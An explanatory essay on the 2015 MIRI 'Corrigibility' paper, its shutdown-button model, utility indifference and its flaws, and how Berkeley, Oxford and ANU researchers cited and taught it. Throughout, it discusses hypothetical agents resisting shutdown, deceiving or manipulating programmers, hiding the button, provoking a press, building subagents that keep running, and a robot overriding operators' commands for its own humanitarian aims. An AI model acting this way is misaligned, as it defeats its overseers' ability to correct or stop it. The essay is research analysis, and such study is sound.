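# How Academic AI Research Received MIRI's 2015 Corrigibility Paper

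## The 2015 paper and the shutdown problem it posed

In AI safety research, an AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct, change or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the concept in *Corrigibility*, presented at a workshop on AI and ethics. They asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system with no incentive to resist correction. They studied one simple case, a button that switches the system off, and reported that no proposal they knew of solved even that. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers in academic AI and machine learning cited the paper, built formal models that answered parts of it, and in many cases rejected its framing.

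Three of the four authors, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. The fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The text came out in October 2014. In its announcement post, *New paper*, MIRI presented corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI" research, then its name for work on advanced AI that benefits people.

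The problem was part of a larger programme. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, divided MIRI's technical work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers repair their mistakes. They used "corrigibility" to mean the reasoning an agent would need in order to cooperate in that way. They thought researchers should not postpone work on it. Researchers might one day hand much of computer science to AI systems, but they could not safely hand any problem, including corrigibility, to a system with an incentive to deceive them.

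### The workshop in Austin

Soares presented the paper in January 2015 in Austin, Texas, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The conference opened with two days of workshops, on 25 and 26 January. Albrecht, Beck and colleagues (2015) count sixteen workshops in *Reports on the 2015 AAAI workshop series*. The workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics was held on Sunday, 25 January, and AAAI lists the AI researcher Toby Walsh as its chair.

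A workshop paper ranks well below a conference paper in this field. Morris, Koenig and colleagues (2015) report in *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that a programme committee of more than a thousand people chose 539 papers from 1,991 submissions for the main conference. For the workshops, Wong (2014), in *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, invited proposals for small, informal meetings of 25 to 65 people, whose organisers would choose attendees based on their submissions. Acceptance therefore shows that the organisers found "Corrigibility" relevant to their theme, but it is weak evidence of what the wider field thought.

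The bibliography dblp lists fourteen papers in its *AAAI Workshop* entry. Going by their titles, about five concern the safety of advanced or autonomous AI, including a second paper by Armstrong and one by the physicist Max Tegmark. Others dealt with the future of work, science fiction as a way to teach AI ethics, and whether a system may lie to persuade someone. One participant, who had come to present work on verifying that a robot behaves ethically, described the day in the University of Liverpool's post *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015). By this account, nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas focused on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five.

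"Corrigibility" appears there only once, in parentheses. Many people at the workshop favoured systems that score every option with a single number and take the highest. The participant noted a drawback, which is that during training such a system might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would force it into lower-scoring choices. This problem is related to the one Soares and colleagues posed, but it is narrower. It involves a trainer overriding a machine that is still learning, whereas their paper considers a finished and very capable agent that foresees its own shutdown.

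The organisers held a second workshop in Phoenix in February 2016, and the balance had shifted towards AI safety. The programme on the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) page lists three sessions on the subject, which filled the whole afternoon and had speakers from several university AI groups. Walsh's own talk that day was titled "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen".

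### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay switched on

The paper rests on an older argument by Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who had been lecturing on the subject since at least 2008. The argument uses two ideas from economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can rank its options. In a talk reproduced on Self-Aware Systems' page *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro motivated this idea with a machine that likes both chess and checkers. When the two compete for its time, the machine needs some way to weigh one against the other. For each available action, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total.

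If such an agent has the goal of playing good chess, being switched off would stop it from playing. Other things being equal, it will therefore choose an action that keeps it running over one that lets it be switched off. This doesn't require fear or a survival instinct, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with nearly anything else.

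Omohundro regarded this as close to obvious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced it to a single sentence and said his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends. He complained that very smart people still disputed it, some of them standing up, red in the face, at his lectures.

Soares and colleagues extended the reasoning about shutdown to changes in an agent's goals. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function $U$ and discovers that its programmers had meant to give it a different one, $U^*$. If they fix the mistake, the agent will stop maximising $U$, which is a bad outcome as measured by $U$. The agent therefore has an incentive to prevent the fix, even though it understands what its programmers intended. Hiding the discrepancy may serve it better than resisting openly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term "treacherous turn" for an extreme case,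 in which an agent behaves as its makers wish until it is too strong for them to correct.

The authors thought mistakes of this kind were likely because search processes find solutions that nobody had in mind. Their example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects designs, to evolve an oscillator circuit. One of the winning designs used its circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating by itself.

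The argument concerns an agent that maximises expected utility, foresees its own shutdown and can do something about it. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems in 2014 were nothing like that, and that when one misbehaved, its programmers stopped it and rewrote it. Omohundro had also qualified the argument in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an essay on the Self-Aware Systems page, where he called such instrumental goals "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Soares and colleagues looked for a contradiction that they could write into the utility function.

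### What a corrigible agent would do

"Corrigibility" begins with an informal description of a corrigible agent. Such an agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it changes, so that any new agent it builds, and any later version of itself, is corrigible too. According to the paper, failure to produce corrigible agents seems reason enough to give up on a project or a whole approach.

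Forbidding bad behaviour and penalising it does not remove the incentive for it. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers, but loses points for anything that meets the definition of deception, has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that fall outside the definition. "Corrigibility" objected to the search itself, even if it was expected to fail, because its success would harm the programmers. The paper compared the penalty to a cooling element that an engineer adds to a toaster because it burns the bread. It called for a design in which the incentive to deceive never arises, and judged it insufficient to leave the agent uncertain about its own utility function.

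The shutdown problem is this ambition in miniature. It asks for a utility function $U$ that meets five conditions, which the authors called desiderata:

1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
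5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal goal.

A programmer can satisfy the first condition alone in a few lines of code. The other conditions start to matter only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building helpers that have no button.

### A model in three steps

The authors pose the problem in a minimal model. The agent takes an action $a_1$ from a finite set. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation $o$, which shows whether they pressed it. The agent then takes a second action, $a_2$, which can be to shut down. The agent has a probability for each observation given each choice of $a_1$, so it can tell that some first actions make a press more likely than others.

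"Corrigibility" models the shutdown problem with two utility functions. $U_N$ is the normal goal, the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, which the paper treats as untrusted because it may contain errors. $U_S$ rewards shutting down. The designer has to combine them into one function $U$, and the obvious way is to use $U_N$ when nobody presses the shutdown button and $U_S$ when somebody does.

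In the simplest version, $U_S$ assigns a fixed reward to shutting down after a press and a lower reward to doing anything else. An agent with only $U_S$ will shut down whether the fixed reward is 1 or 1,000. Once the designer combines the two functions, however, the agent can compare a future with a press to a future without one, so the size of the reward matters a great deal.

Suppose the normal task is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can hide the button, which lowers the task's value to 9 and the chance of a press to 0.1. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and hiding it has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the agent hides it.

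Now suppose shutdown is worth 20, and that at the same loss of 1 the agent can alarm its programmers so badly that they press the button nine times in ten. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. Raising the alarm is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent raises the alarm. The authors considered this the more perverse outcome. The button exists so that people can stop a machine that is doing harm, and an agent that cannot reach the button itself might do harm on purpose to make them press it.

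Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper prove both effects in general. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, there is a level of reward for shutdown below which the agent will take that action. For any costly action that makes a press more likely, there is a level above which the agent will take it. In the example the two levels are 7.75 and 10.25, and any reward between them gives the agent no reason to meddle. As the cost of meddling falls towards zero, both levels approach 10, which is what the agent can expect if nobody presses the button. In this simple case, making the reward for shutdown equal to the most the agent could get by carrying on would therefore solve the problem.

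### Utility indifference

A fixed reward will not stay right for long. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it had the day before, and one whose prospects collapse may start to find shutdown attractive. To keep the two futures level, Soares and colleagues used a variant of utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's that corrects the utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. They left $U_N$ untouched for the case without a press. For the case with one, they added an adjustment $f(a_1)$ to $U_S$:

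$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] \;-\; E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

$E$ is the expected value given the agent's first action and whether the button is pressed. If the button is pressed, the left term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The right term subtracts the utility the agent expects to get from $U_S$ by shutting down, which removes its reason to seek a press.

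With the correction, if someone presses the button, the agent expects $E[U_S \mid \text{press}]$ from shutting down, plus the bonus $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$, minus a penalty of exactly $E[U_S \mid \text{press}]$. The first and last terms cancel, leaving the bonus, which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses. Since both futures have the same value, the probability of a press drops out of the calculation. The agent will therefore not give up any amount of $U_N$, however small, to make a press more or less likely, which is the substance of Theorem 4. In the numerical example, hiding the button is now worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 10, whatever the utility of shutting down.

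The agent also obeys the shutdown button. By the time it sees a press, it has already taken $a_1$, so $f(a_1)$ is a constant and the best remaining action is the one that scores highest under $U_S$. This result, Theorem 3, satisfies the first of the five conditions.

The correction seems to work so far, but it has a drawback. Theorem 5 shows that, until the agent sees the button pressed, it behaves exactly like an agent with the goal $U_N$ that is certain nobody will ever press it. Such an agent doesn't prepare for shutdown, and it interprets the absence of a press in an odd way.

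### Machinery that does not stop

The missing provision matters as soon as the agent builds something. "Corrigibility" gives the example of an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this would take a little effort that it could otherwise spend on building.

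Suppose a task is worth 10, and writing the halt function lowers that to 9.99. Let $U_S$ be 0 if everything stops safely after a press and −1,000 if the machines keep running. After a press, an agent that writes the halt function expects 0 from $U_S$, a bonus of 9.99 and a penalty of 0, for a total of 9.99. An agent that leaves it out expects −1,000 from $U_S$ and a bonus of 10, but the penalty term subtracts the expected −1,000, which adds 1,000 back and brings the total to 10. Leaving the function out therefore scores 0.01 higher, even when someone presses the button and the machines do not stop.

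Theorem 6 generalises this. If one opening action is even slightly better than another under $U_N$, the agent takes it, no matter how much worse it is under $U_S$. The same applies to new hardware, new processes and changes to the agent's own code. The agent will shut itself down on command but leave behind machines and programs that will not shut down, so it completely fails the fourth condition.

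The authors did not think a neater formula would solve this problem. An agent that behaves exactly as $U_N$ requires until someone presses the button cannot also spend effort on anything that has no value under $U_N$. Their fifth condition, read strictly, contradicts their fourth, and they conceded that they could not say how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its creations obedient. Requiring this "at all costs" would not work, because the agent might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They noted that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure, but an agent under it still acts as though it held false beliefs and therefore accepts bad gambles.

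### Managing the news

The other failure arises because the bonus is conditioned on "no press", which makes it an average over only the futures in which the button stays untouched. An agent can gain by changing which futures those are, though not by changing how many there are.

The authors illustrate this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 under $U_N$ if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can either watch the toss or build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If it watches, half the futures without a press are heads, because the coin is fair and has no connection with the button. The expected value of $U_N$ given no press is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, every future without a press is heads, and the expected value rises to 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so the agent builds the arm.

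The arm has no effect on the coin, which still comes up tails half the time. It only adds a shutdown when that happens. But after that shutdown, the correction credits the agent with the average value of the futures without a press, and because of the arm, those futures no longer include tails. The bad outcomes therefore no longer count against the agent. Soares and colleagues borrowed the phrase "managing the news" from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 for a similar fault in evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken.

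The behaviour is only odd in the coin example, but the same calculation applies when the outcome the agent wants is very unlikely. The agent can bet everything on that outcome and arrange to be shut down in every other case. If it has no access to its button, it could commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that its programmers will press it. The agent can also have an incentive to prevent shutdown. Suppose $U_N$ is mistaken, which is the situation the button was meant for, and the programmers would be inclined to switch the agent off just when it receives what $U_N$ counts as very good news. The agent then has an incentive to influence the programmers until they lose that inclination. Indifference therefore breaks the second and third conditions despite Theorem 4, which covers only actions that leave the agent worse off under $U_N$.

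"Corrigibility" presents this failure as the more likely of the two to have a remedy. The agent treats a press after tails as though it made tails less likely. An agent that instead considered what would happen if nobody pressed the button, with the coin's result unchanged, might avoid that mistake. The paper leaves this idea for future work.

### What the authors left open

The model assumes that the programmers already have $U_S$. In practice, even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, they would still have to write $U_S$ and decide what counts as shutting down. A program on a single computer can save its state and cut the power. Shutdown is harder to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it stops controlling its cranes at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days.

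The authors studied the shutdown button as a toy model and did not expect anyone to install it. The model was small enough to analyse completely, and they hoped it would teach them something about deception and manipulation in general. They thought it quite likely that their framework, which blended two utility functions, would look nothing like the one researchers eventually used to describe corrigible reasoning. They also thought the solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, though they could not say what would replace it.

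The paper's theorems are narrower than its conclusion, covering only particular ways of combining $U_N$ and $U_S$. The authors raised the possibility that no simple combination will work. They also expected, but did not prove, that the incentive to deceive will be hard to remove under any framework. In the closing pages they called the field "wide open".

In an early response to the paper, Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, applied with Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI for a grant of 200,000 dollars over two years. Their proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*, restates the problem: an agent has an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it expects more from its normal goal than from shutdown, and an incentive to cause the press if it expects less. They set out to prove either that some method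 makes an agent completely corrigible in this simple scenario or that no method can.

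## Who cited and taught the paper, and for what

Researchers who cite a paper may be building on its results, disagreeing with them, or just in need of a reference for a term. Why researchers cited "Corrigibility" therefore reveals more about its reception than how often they did, which is also hard to interpret. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of AI powerful enough to transform society, has citation counts for nearly all its papers. But its compilers aimed for full coverage only from 2016, the year after the Austin workshop, and only for safety-focused organisations. They also warned that a citation count measures, at best, how much people discuss a paper.

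Four documents from 2015 to 2018 give a better idea of what academics wanted from "Corrigibility": a list of research priorities, a grant proposal, a game-theoretic model and a literature review. None shares an author with the paper. All four take a term or a problem from it, but none adopts its formula for utility indifference.

### Corrigibility as a research priority

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) listed research they thought would help society benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls. The article, first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, drew on comments from participants at a conference that year. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

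They divided the computer science research into four areas. Verification concerns whether a system was built right, validity whether it was the right system to build, security how to prevent manipulation by outsiders, and control how to fix a system that was built wrong. For control in the short term, they had in mind vehicles and weapons, where part of the difficulty is how a machine should hand control to a person. In the long term, they thought control would require corrigible systems.

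Following Omohundro, Russell and colleagues reasoned that a system's tendency to keep itself running becomes a problem if its owners want to deactivate it, repurpose it or change how it makes decisions. They cited "Corrigibility" as the source of the name for systems without this tendency, and wrote that theoretical and practical work on them "appears tractable and useful". They cited it again when suggesting that designers might be able to find utility functions or decision processes under which a system will not try to avoid shutdown.

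Both citations simplify the paper. Russell and colleagues would count a system as corrigible if it merely didn't avoid changes, whereas Soares and colleagues also required, among other things, that it be honest with its programmers. Russell and colleagues were also more hopeful, writing that designing such a utility function "may be possible". Soares and colleagues had tried and had found none that met their five conditions. Russell and colleagues did not misreport this result, but readers who did not look up the reference would not have learned that the attempt had failed.

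The 8,000 signatures are weak evidence of interest in corrigibility. The letter supported a list of priorities that also included labour-market forecasts, liability for self-driving cars and privacy, and corrigibility takes up one paragraph of the article. The authors argued that even a small chance of building very capable systems, if non-negligible, justified a modest investment, much as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. They did not ask readers to believe that such systems were close. Some people had called this agenda "anti-AI", which the authors vigorously disputed.

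### From the grant proposal to the off-switch game

Russell and MIRI's LaVictoire used the paper much more heavily in their proposal. They adopted the word "corrigible" for agents with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. They described the shutdown problem correctly, including the point that making an agent obey the button is trivial by itself. They called the existing results "preliminary work" and planned to begin their own theoretical analysis by extending them.

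One of the extensions concerned the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Standard AI models treat an agent as separate from its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. A real program runs on hardware that it may be able to alter, and its reward channel is also part of the world. Russell and MIRI's LaVictoire wanted a model that includes all of this, because they thought it would help with cases that the 2015 paper could only speculate about. They described an automated scientist, spread over several computers, that shuts down safely on command while the subagents it has created keep running the laboratories. The construction machinery example in the 2015 paper involves the same failure.

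They also gave an example in which the robot's values seem admirable. A robot that has learned it should relieve human suffering is given a command by its operators, but decides to travel to a distant country with a humanitarian crisis instead. They thought this behaviour laudable in one sense but clearly not corrigible. Learning good values would therefore not be enough to guarantee that an agent obeys.

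The proposal also contains an idea that the 2015 paper did not develop. A person presses the shutdown button because the agent's utility function is making it misbehave, so a press is evidence that the function is wrong. An agent that aims to maximise the human's utility, but is not certain what that utility is, might accept shutdown because it learns from the press. Russell and MIRI's LaVictoire said they would either show that this works or prove that it cannot, and they hoped to have their first model by the summer of 2016.

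Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out a version of this idea later that year in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). They analysed a robot that is unsure what a human wants and chooses whether to leave its off switch working. They cited "Corrigibility" for the shutdown problem, which they said was similar in spirit to their model.

### How accurately the Berkeley paper described its predecessor

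Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the 2015 paper in their introduction, model description and review of related work. The three accounts differ, and each is slightly wrong.

According to the introduction, Soares and colleagues found that a designer can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The words "at best" present a finding about one method as a general limit. Soares and colleagues did not prove that nothing better exists, and they suggested a possible remedy for one of the correction's two main faults. Indifference was the most promising method they had examined, but it had failed, and they did not regard it as the best outcome available.

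Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the paper more credit in their review of related work. They say it shows that indifference to shutdown is one way to create corrigible agents, and that it provides a generic method for producing that indifference from any given utility function. This is fair if "corrigible" has the meaning they give it in the preceding sentence, where they define corrigible agents as agents that allow people to switch them off. Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper proves that an indifferent agent shuts down when it sees the button pressed.

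This is wrong by the 2015 paper's own definition, however, as the construction machinery and coin toss examples show. Someone who knew the 2015 work only from *The Off-Switch Game* would conclude that MIRI already had a working method and that Berkeley had found a more natural one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human's decision to press the off switch as random, unrelated to whether the robot's plan is any good. Suppose the plan is worth 10, being switched off is worth 0, and the human lets the robot proceed half the time. If the robot waits for the human, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it acts at once, it gets 10, so it bypasses the human.

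They describe this case as analogous to the indifference results of 2015, but the robot in the example isn't indifferent. It would be indifferent only if the plan were worth exactly nothing or if the robot were certain what the human would do. It behaves more like the agent in Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper, which prevents a button press because shutdown gives it too little utility. Unlike the agent in the indifference results, the robot receives no compensation for a press.

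The central claim of *The Off-Switch Game* is that a robot will want to preserve its off switch if it is uncertain about the human's utility and learns about it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present uncertainty as the key difference between their formulation and the earlier one. Their most important omission is that Soares and colleagues had already discussed leaving an agent uncertain about its utility function and had judged this insufficient. They also do not mention the reasons for that judgment. A reader could not have learned from the paper that the two groups disagreed about its central idea.

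### A small circle

The two groups knew each other's work well, so lack of contact does not explain these inaccuracies. In summer 2016, MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* included a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell on designing an off switch for a system that is corrigible but still functional. Another page of the programme lists corrigibility as a topic under the names of Russell and LaVictoire.

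In his slides on the off switch, Hadfield-Menell defined an agent as corrigible if it "tolerates or assists" many forms of outside correction. This is close to the 2015 paper's definition and broader than the one in *The Off-Switch Game*. He addressed the talk to an imaginary sceptic, an AI researcher named Sarah, who sees no need to worry about advanced AI because people can turn off any system that becomes a problem. He replied that there are ordinary engineering difficulties, such as the cost of turning a system off, and an extraordinary one, which is that the system may act to prevent its shutdown.

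Berkeley's *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) appeared in the same series of workshops as MIRI's paper. AAAI's 2017 workshop on AI, ethics and society took place in San Francisco on 4 February. Toby Walsh, who had chaired the Austin workshop, edited the volume of its papers.

Other citing authors had ties to the same institutions. Daniel Dewey wrote the research priorities with Russell and Tegmark while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong also worked. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund *The Off-Switch Game*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research, also helped fund it. But the Berkeley researchers were also funded by the US National Science Foundation and their university's centre for research on deep learning and driving. In the corrigibility proposal,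 Russell mentioned funding for his related work from the Future of Life Institute and from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Corrigibility had therefore reached a group with conventional academic funding, although it did so through a few people who met regularly.

### Four approaches in a review from 2018

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) came from the Australian National University, further from this circle. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that equals or exceeds humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The review appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a major AI conference, and its authors meant it as an accessible collection of references for a new field.

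They compared research agendas published by several organisations and found seven problems that appeared in more than one, including corrigibility. They framed it as the question of whether an agent will cooperate while people try to fix mistakes they made in its design or construction. They credited Soares and colleagues with the name, which Robert Miles, later known for his videos about AI safety, had suggested in an online discussion in May 2014. They connected the problem with MIRI's agent-foundations agenda and with DeepMind's work on safe interruptibility, which concerns learning agents that people interrupt.

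Everitt and colleagues refer to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI and elsewhere, under other problems, such as avoiding side effects and exploring safely, but not in the same passage. They see that agenda, DeepMind's, and a later one from MIRI as attempts to bring "lofty" problems down to concrete ones in machine learning. They find that the connection to AGI has "all but vanished" in a 2017 agenda from a larger group of Berkeley computer scientists.

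The review also cites "Corrigibility" on the problem of subagents. An AGI may create helpers, for example by running copies of its own code on other machines, and these may keep running after the original shuts down. If the helpers create their own helpers, they may spread like a disease. Everitt and colleagues placed this among the less obvious problems, which had received comparatively little attention. Their account is accurate and matches the fourth of the five conditions in "Corrigibility".

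They do not mention the paper when they discuss solutions. They say there are three approaches to countering an agent's tendency to preserve itself, but describe four: indifference, ignorance, uncertainty and continuous testing.

**Indifference** means changing the reward function, for example by adding a term, so that the agent has no preference between certain future events, such as being shut down and not being shut down. The review attributes the method to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and mentions that Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had used it to modify popular learning algorithms. It omits the objections that Soares and colleagues had raised in 2015. Elsewhere, it describes subagents as a danger, but it does not note that the indifferent agent in the 2015 paper has no reason to make its subagents shut down.

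**Ignorance** means building an agent that behaves as if it will certainly never be shut down or have its software changed. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will always act optimally afterwards, so the agent disregards the possibility that somebody will change its behaviour later. Everitt and colleagues cited Armstrong's 2017 paper for a proof that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense.

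Theorem 5 of "Corrigibility" is already a result of this type, and it has the same weakness, because an ignorant agent does not prepare for shutdown either.

**Uncertainty** is the Berkeley approach, which uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a robot does not know the human goal it serves and must infer it from the human's behaviour. The agent treats the human's decision to turn it off as evidence that being off is better than staying on. Everitt and colleagues wrote that this leads "naturally" to corrigible agents, given certain assumptions about how rational the human is and how uncertain the agent is. They added that the agent may ignore a shutdown command if the human is likely to choose badly, and that researchers disagreed about whether this was desirable or a flaw.

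**Continuous testing**, proposed by the philosopher Thomas Arnold and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, runs an agent through simulated ethical tests to detect misbehaviour early. Unlike the other three approaches, it does not change the agent's incentives, though it may help people notice in time that they need to intervene.

The review's most useful comment on the reasoning behind "Corrigibility" comes in a different section, on self-modification. It concerns the argument, which the authors trace to Omohundro and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that an agent will not want anyone to change its goal. In a paper from 2016, Everitt and others had worked out three conditions under which it holds:

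1. The agent uses a model of the world to compare possible futures, and it judges them by its current utility function.
2. The agent can predict how a change to itself would affect what it does later.
3. The utility function does not itself favour such changes.

Many learning agents do not meet these conditions. A model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions earn reward, so it does not meet the first. A Q-learning agent does not meet the second, because it assumes that it will always act optimally. An agent that learns its reward function from people may not meet the third. The 2015 argument is therefore sound for the foresighted planner it was meant to describe, but it does not automatically apply to the reinforcement learners that most researchers in the field were building at the time.

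### Reading lists

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, treated corrigibility as a separate research area. Corrigibility is one of fourteen categories in the center's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, alongside subjects such as probability theory and moral philosophy. The compilers gave each work a priority from 1, the highest, to 5. "Corrigibility" and *The Off-Switch Game* both have priority 2, the highest given to any work in the category.

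In their annotations, the compilers wrote that the 2015 paper describes an open problem, and called the Berkeley paper a "principled approach" to it. They also suggested that corrigibility might be a special case of preference inference, the task of learning what people want. If so, a system that had learned enough about human preferences would need no separate solution for corrigibility. Soares and colleagues had treated corrigibility as a separate problem because they expected designers to make mistakes, including in how a system learns its goals.

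The bibliography introduces the topic with a cleaning robot intelligent enough to realise that it can't clean the house once somebody turns it off. In the example, a corrigible robot might change its goal from cleaning to shutting down when it sees that someone is about to deactivate it. The example is a good introduction for newcomers, but it illustrates only the easy part of the shutdown problem, obedience once the button is pressed.

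The category also suggests how few people worked on the subject. Of its six works, one is "Corrigibility" itself and three share an author with it: Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents, an early paper on indifference by Armstrong, and a formal model of instrumental goals by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. A fifth, a blog post, has a co-author from MIRI. Only *The Off-Switch Game* came entirely from other researchers.

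MIRI's work is also prominent elsewhere in the bibliography. The compilers gave the highest priority to a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, and to a shortened version of a MIRI paper on reasoning under logical uncertainty. The centre evidently wanted its students to know MIRI's ideas, even though its own researchers were pursuing a different solution to the shutdown problem.

A second list, the Future of Life Institute's *Introductory resources on AI safety research*, has a combined heading for "interruptibility / corrigibility". The 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*, appears there after *The Off-Switch Game* and two papers on interrupting learning agents, with a one-line annotation about designing systems without incentives to resist correction by their creators. Interruptibility and corrigibility are different problems, since an agent can learn normally despite interruptions and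 still, if it is capable enough, plan to prevent its shutdown. By grouping them, the compilers presented the 2015 paper as part of a body of work that machine-learning researchers could recognise.

### University courses

Reading lists of this kind served people already interested in AI safety. University courses reached a wider group of students, but those that covered AI safety between 2016 and 2018 relied mainly on other texts.

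In autumn 2016, two seminars on the American west coast scheduled "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" within a few months of its release. The University of Washington's *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* (2016) planned a discussion of it for 12 October, a week after one on a report by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. A seminar at UC Santa Barbara (2016) assigned it for two consecutive weeks, adding material on the European Union's "right to explanation" in the second. The organisers also planned to cover machine learning that people can interpret and distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike its training data.

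A course at Columbia in the spring of 2018 spent far more time on advanced AI, but "Corrigibility" is not on its syllabus. Students read the first fifteen chapters of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which sets out the argument about instrumental goals at length. For a session on "concrete AI safety" on 19 March, they had to read "Concrete Problems" and the Berkeley paper that introduced CIRL, while DeepMind's set of simple test environments for AI safety was optional.

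The omission is informative because the course covered the subject. Its reading list included the philosophical case for worrying about powerful agents and a technical framework that its inventors thought could make robots accept correction, but not the shutdown problem, which connects the two. A teacher looking for a technical text may have preferred a paper that offered a framework for further work to one that ended with a list of failures.

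In their review, Everitt and colleagues mention a Stanford seminar on AI safety, taught by Dorsa Sadigh, a computer scientist who works on robots and their interaction with people. The programme for the seminar, *CS 521* (2018), consists of weekly talks by guests from universities and industry, and neither "Corrigibility" nor the concept of corrigibility appears in it.

The speakers that spring covered self-driving cars at Lyft, images that fool neural networks, cryptography for machine learning, and verifying systems with learned components. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley spoke about robots that learn without leaving a safe region. Two talks dealt with more general AI. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, discussed how to train systems on tasks with no simple measure of success, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a judge on the Supreme Court of California, discussed why governments would find it hard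 to regulate AGI. For most of these speakers, safety meant that a machine should work as intended in traffic, in the air or under attack. None of the abstracts mentions that a machine might resist an operator who tries to turn it off.

On 1 November 2017, Ngo gave a seminar in the University of Cambridge's engineering department, *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility* (Ngo, 2017), on whether robots that infer human preferences will accept correction. The announcement lists *The Off-Switch Game* as reading and defines a corrigible system as one that has an incentive to accept human corrections, a stronger requirement than having no incentive to resist them. This definition fits the Berkeley approach, in which the robot expects to gain from the human's judgement. An indifferent agent would not meet this definition, since it has nothing to gain from a correction. Ngo also said that researchers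 disagreed about whether inferring preferences could guarantee corrigibility in every case.

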